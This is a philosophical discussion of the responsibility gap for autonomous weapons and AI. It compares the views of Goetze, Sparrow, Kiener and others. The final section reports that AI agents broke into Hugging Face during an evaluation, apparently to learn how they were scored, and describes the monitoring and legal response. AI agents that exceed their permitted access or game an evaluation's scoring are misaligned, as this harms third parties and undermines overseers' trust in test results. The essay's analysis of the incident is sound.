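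Goetze and Sparrow can both be right if Sparrow means only blame and punishment. But Sparrow also states a general principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. If responsibility includes obligations to apologise and make amends, Alex's case is a counterexample, because Betty freely chose to rob people and Alex still owes the victims something.

The comparison also creates a difficulty for Goetze, who says that parents' entanglement may weaken as their children become more independent. If the same is true of machines, the developers of a highly autonomous weapon owe its victims less than the developers of a simple one, which is close to what Sparrow says about blame. However, grown children, unlike weapons, become responsible for themselves, so Betty's victims can hold her responsible. Developers and officers also prepare a weapon for one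 particular job and decide when it is ready, which parents don't usually do with a child.

Of Sparrow's several reasons why someone must be responsible for deaths in war, the demand for respect is the one Goetze's account goes furthest towards meeting. Sparrow says we owe our enemies someone who accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, or who can be held responsible for it. Taking responsibility seems to be one way of accepting it. An army that investigates each death, apologises and compensates the family is not treating the dead like vermin. But in Sparrow's example, the machine decided to bomb the surrendering soldiers. Officers can accept responsibility for sending the machine and for the deaths that followed, but nobody can accept the decision as their own.

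An apology also comes too late to change how anyone treated the soldiers while they were alive. Sparrow argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect for them. Critics replied in the same journal that autonomous weapons don't really differ from accepted weapons on this point. If they are right, Sparrow's objection applies equally to accepted weapons, whatever anyone does afterwards.

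The relatives would also get part of the explanation that Sparrow thinks they are owed. The developers and officers can say what the weapon did and, if they can find out, why. But if the weapon had calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, the relatives would know why the soldiers died, yet nobody could defend that reason, or repent of it, as their own.

Goetze's account doesn't answer Sparrow's argument about punishment, because people who are entangled but not at fault don't deserve punishment. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. The account also doesn't resolve Sparrow's practical worry about prosecutions. Having to apologise and repair faults may make developers and officers more careful, but it is unlikely to deter an army willing to commit war crimes. Sparrow adds that the rule against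 attacking civilians makes sense only if we can specify who is responsible for attacks that break it. Someone who apologises for an attack without being at fault has not broken the rule, so Goetze's account doesn't answer this point either.

Goetze's account avoids one injustice that worried Sparrow. The commanding officer has to apologise and explain but doesn't take the blame for a choice the machine made. For this to work, an army would have to make sure nobody treated the apology as a confession.

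Goetze doesn't claim that this makes using autonomous weapons permissible. Whether Sparrow's conclusion still follows depends on whether a just war requires someone others can justly blame for a death, or only someone who will answer for it. Landmines suggest that having someone to answer for a death is not enough, although they are also wrong because they can't tell a child from a soldier. The soldiers who laid the mine in Johnson's example could go to the dead child's parents, apologise and pay for the funeral, and they should. But few people would think that promising this beforehand made laying the mine acceptable.

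## Rival answers and objections to Goetze's

In a 2022 paper, Goetze rejects four other ways of dealing with the responsibility gap before turning to entanglement. Goetze calls them workarounds because each introduces a new practice instead of drawing on moral practices that people already have.

### The four solutions Goetze rejects

Some writers would rely on strict legal liability, which makes people pay for certain kinds of harm without finding them at fault. The law already applies it to people who handle explosives. Goetze thinks this may be good policy, but it leaves open whether we should think any worse of a developer who has to pay, or whether developers deserve credit when a system does good. Laws also vary from place to place and can be unjust, so they can't determine what developers morally owe.

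Others would revise the theory of moral responsibility so that it no longer requires control. Robert Adams thinks people can be to blame for anger they didn't choose, and Angela Smith thinks people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgements of right and wrong. Adams's view doesn't settle which of the many people who helped cause a harm we should blame. Smith's view doesn't fit a developer who thinks it wrong to kill child soldiers, tries to stop a drone from killing them, and is horrified when it does.

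A third group would blame the computer. Thomas Hellström suggests that systems trained by reinforcement learning may be sensitive to something like praise and blame. Goetze replies that this changes the subject, because retraining a system is like retraining a dangerous dog, and nobody thinks retraining a dog holds it morally responsible. Building moral rules into the system wouldn't help either, since following rules isn't the same as understanding them. This was easier to say in 2022 than it is now, because current language models can discuss moral reasons at length, which is more than checking a list of rules. That ability still doesn't show that punishing them would make sense.

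Professional codes come closest to what Goetze wants. But a computing association can't stop an expelled member from working in the field, whereas a doctor found guilty of malpractice may have to stop practising. Goetze's deeper objection is that a code can assign responsibility to developers without explaining why it is theirs.

The charge that these solutions are arbitrary is more justified for some than for others. Owners have long had to pay for the damage their animals do, and one of Goetze's own examples of entanglement is the owner of a dog that bites a passer-by. But Goetze is right that paying for the damage doesn't settle what else the owner should do.

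### A commander who accepts blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of Sparrow's argument, including that it is unfair simply to assign the blame to an officer. But they think an officer could agree to take it. They propose making it a condition of office that a president or general accept blame and punishment for whatever the army's autonomous weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility, because the person accepts it without knowing what the weapons will do.

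Champagne and Tonkens think a signature can connect someone to a massacre they didn't order. They compare this connection to the one between the word "chair" and chairs, which exists only because people have agreed on it. They admit that choosing someone to blame in this way is usually scapegoating, but they think informed consent makes it fair. They also point out that armed forces already do something similar. A ship's captain accepts blame for the officers' actions, even when nobody can trace those actions back to the captain, in return for the prestige of the post.

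The best argument for the proposal is that a leader who expects to be punished for a massacre has good reason to test the weapons thoroughly or not to use them. Champagne and Tonkens conclude that if nobody is willing to sign, nobody should deploy the weapons. The proposal would also give prosecutors a person to charge, which Sparrow thinks they need and Goetze's account can't provide.

But blaming people implies that they did something wrong. A general who was reckless in sending the weapons out deserves blame whether or not she signed, and signing doesn't make her guilty if she took every reasonable precaution. A state might still punish her because she agreed to it, and this might well deter other generals, but the relatives of the dead would see an innocent person go to prison.

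Goetze avoids this problem by asking only for apologies and amends, which the general owes because her choices helped bring about the deaths. Champagne and Tonkens do not require that her choices contributed to the deaths, since they think prior agreement is enough.

### Answerability without fault

It is easier to see how people could volunteer for answerability. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener builds on his earlier view that suitably placed people can become answerable for harm caused by AI simply by declaring themselves answerable, before or after the harm. The declaration works much like a promise. If I promise to help you move house, you can insist on my help or release me from the promise. Similarly, a developer who takes responsibility gives the injured person a right to an explanation and the choice of whether to demand it. Only people who had something to do with the system have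 this power, because an apology from a stranger would mean little. Using it is often optional, but can be a duty if the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully respond.

This view resembles Enoch's, and Goetze's reply to Enoch applies to it too, since a developer seems to owe an apology before she declares anything. It also leaves victims with nobody to turn to if no one volunteers.

Kiener's later account doesn't depend on volunteers. A person is answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

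1. The person caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
2. The person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener calls this strict moral answerability because it requires no fault. Williams's lorry driver meets both conditions, since he ran over the child and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents. *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Kiener 2025) presents the case as a paradox of three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true, and offers strict answerability as the best solution.

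The argument for it starts from John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to do what it requires. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least make it up to them. Kiener thinks the same is true of the driver's obligation to avoid hitting people. The driver can no longer protect the child, but he can answer to the parents, and it would be disrespectful to tell them that the death had nothing to do with him. He may only need to say that he did his best and couldn't have prevented it.

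With AI, many people may meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but one foggy day they cause one together. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and in a real case the testers, regulators and interface designers might be as well. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. The difficulty is then practical, because nobody can question all these people and it seems unfair to pick out a few.

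For developers, Kiener's two conditions are clearer than Goetze's ties of identity and agency, and lead to much the same duties. They also explain the lorry driver's case without requiring that he be entangled with his past self. But they don't explain why Daphnée should do anything about her ancestor's slave-owning, which she neither caused nor could have guarded against.

They may also miss some of the cases that worried Matthias. If a system causes a kind of harm nobody had thought of, it is unclear whether anyone had an obligation to guard against it. The answer depends on how broadly the harm is described. Someone probably had an obligation to guard against injuries to bystanders, for example, but perhaps nobody had an obligation to guard against the specific way this injury happened. Goetze's account doesn't depend on the description, because the developers' choices shaped the system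 either way.

### Is there a gap at all?

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. Some of the harms that machines cause are nobody's fault. For the rest, they think, someone is indirectly to blame, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that the very idea of a gap is incoherent:

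1. In a responsibility gap, blame is fitting but it is impossible to blame any human being.
2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
3. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
4. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, and there can be no responsibility gaps.

They think that overlooking indirect blame is part of why people believe in responsibility gaps. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he could have decided not to drive. Indirect blame can also fall on someone else. If a factory's safety officers forget to install a safety measure and a machine injures a worker, the officers are to blame even though the staff running the machine have an excuse.

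Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also criticise Sparrow's comparison of the weapon to a human soldier, who would face a war crimes charge for doing the same thing. They argue that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and we don't think anything is missing when a young child isn't to blame. They think the real problem is a "control gap", in which the machine has less control than it should and so exposes people to unacceptable risks. Those who design, build and regulate the machine have a duty to prevent this.

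The argument for incoherence depends heavily on its first premise. Matthias can say that nobody deserves blame for certain harms, and that this is troubling as such harms become common, without also saying that blame is fitting. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) is less dismissive. It argues that the current concept is defective and proposes splitting it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

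The point about indirect blame is more persuasive, and many supposed gaps probably disappear once someone looks closely at the people behind the machine. But some harms will still be nobody's fault. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such a harm "merely an accident". The lorry driver's collision was an accident too, and he still owes the family something. Goetze could accept almost everything they say about blame and still ask what people should do after the accident.

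### Four objections to entanglement

These objections are reconstructions, and none comes from a published critic of Goetze. Some use arguments that other writers make about the responsibility gap in general.

One could object that Goetze changes the subject, which is Goetze's own charge against people who blame the computer. Matthias and Sparrow ask who deserves blame, but Goetze's answer tells us who should apologise. Goetze writes that unless our concept of moral responsibility can bridge the gap, it will be unclear whether technologists deserve any praise or blame, and moral entanglement does not make this any clearer.

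Goetze can reply that apologising for harm one didn't control is at least a recognised way of taking responsibility, which retraining a computer is not. Kiener, defending strict answerability, gives the stronger reply that there is a gap only if something we need is missing. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but this leaves no gap because we don't need anyone to be. If the people behind a system explain what happened, apologise and put things right, it is unclear why we would also need to blame someone who did nothing wrong.

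Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think one of the main questions in this debate is the importance of reactive attitudes (feelings such as resentment towards those who wrong us). People who think these attitudes matter a great deal will find Goetze's answer incomplete. Kiener's reply seems right for ordinary accidents, but it is less convincing for Sparrow's massacre, where the relatives have good reason to want someone punished.

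Another worry is that Goetze's argument proves too much. Developers know that the system will sometimes fail, and they release it anyway. If these choices are enough to entangle developers, the same choices may also be enough to make them blameworthy, as the point about indirect blame suggests.

The best reply is that contributing to a harm is different from being at fault for it. The lorry driver also chose to drive, knowing that lorries sometimes kill people. But Goetze often argues only that it is hard to establish who is to blame, and an investigation may remove that difficulty. A company might prefer to apologise for something it calls nobody's fault, so that nobody checks whether it was careless. Goetze's account therefore needs an inquiry into fault alongside the apology. Kiener's account allows for one, since we often find out whether people met their obligations by asking them to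 answer for a harm.

Another objection is that Goetze's appeal to identity seems to excuse the indifferent programmer. The gravy case suggests a reply. Goetze says that if the parents only scold the child, we may think they have failed to grasp something about being a parent. We would say this especially of indifferent parents, so their duty must come from what the role requires rather than from how much they care.

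The same reasoning applies to developers. Someone who tests software for cars has an obligation to guard against crashes, whether or not they enjoy the job. *From Model Performance to Claim* similarly appeals to what the role of a machine-learning scientist involves. Goetze could adopt this reply, but would then need another way to measure the strength of a developer's duties, such as how much the developer contributed.

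Finally, Goetze doesn't divide up the duties within a large team, so it is unclear what a tester who checked one component owes. Kiener borrows an answer from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denies that responsibility is like a pie whose slices shrink as more people share it. A small contribution may weaken the tester's duty to answer, and victims may have reason to approach others first, but the tester still has the duty.

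Even so, a grieving family doesn't want apologies from three hundred people. Kiener suggests that someone who takes responsibility gives others permission to hold them answerable, so singling them out is no longer unfair. An organisation could name this person in advance, as Champagne and Tonkens propose, but their role would be to give answers rather than to take the blame. The organisation could also pay the compensation itself, so the family wouldn't have to work out anyone's share.

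### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated their behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked.

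OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". By October, according to its own *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

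If California is right, people at OpenAI should have known what could happen and some of them may deserve ordinary blame, so this isn't a responsibility gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would expect this, and would add that agents with so little control over their own conduct posed an unacceptable risk.

If the allegation fails, the developers still have obligations on Goetze's account. The agents were trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, and people had designed that evaluation and chosen what to reward in training, so the developers can hardly regard the attack as a stranger would. They owe Hugging Face an explanation, an apology and help with any damage. METR's findings provide part of the explanation, and closer monitoring is the kind of change Goetze asks for. Calling the attack a warning shot acknowledges that it was serious, but isn't an apology.

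These duties also apply straight away, whereas a court may take years to decide who was at fault. But the lawsuit may make an apology less likely, because OpenAI's lawyers will worry that it sounds like an admission of fault.

Under Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, a senior person would have accepted the blame before the evaluation began, and might have insisted on stronger safeguards first. On Kiener's account, the people who trained the agents, those who designed the evaluation and those who were supposed to keep it isolated are probably all answerable. Hugging Face can't reasonably question each of them, so someone has to speak for OpenAI. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that philosophers often regard organisations as moral agents in their own right, in which case OpenAI itself could be to blame. Goetze says less about that possibility, although OpenAI is better able than any of its programmers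 to change how it runs evaluations or compensate Hugging Face.
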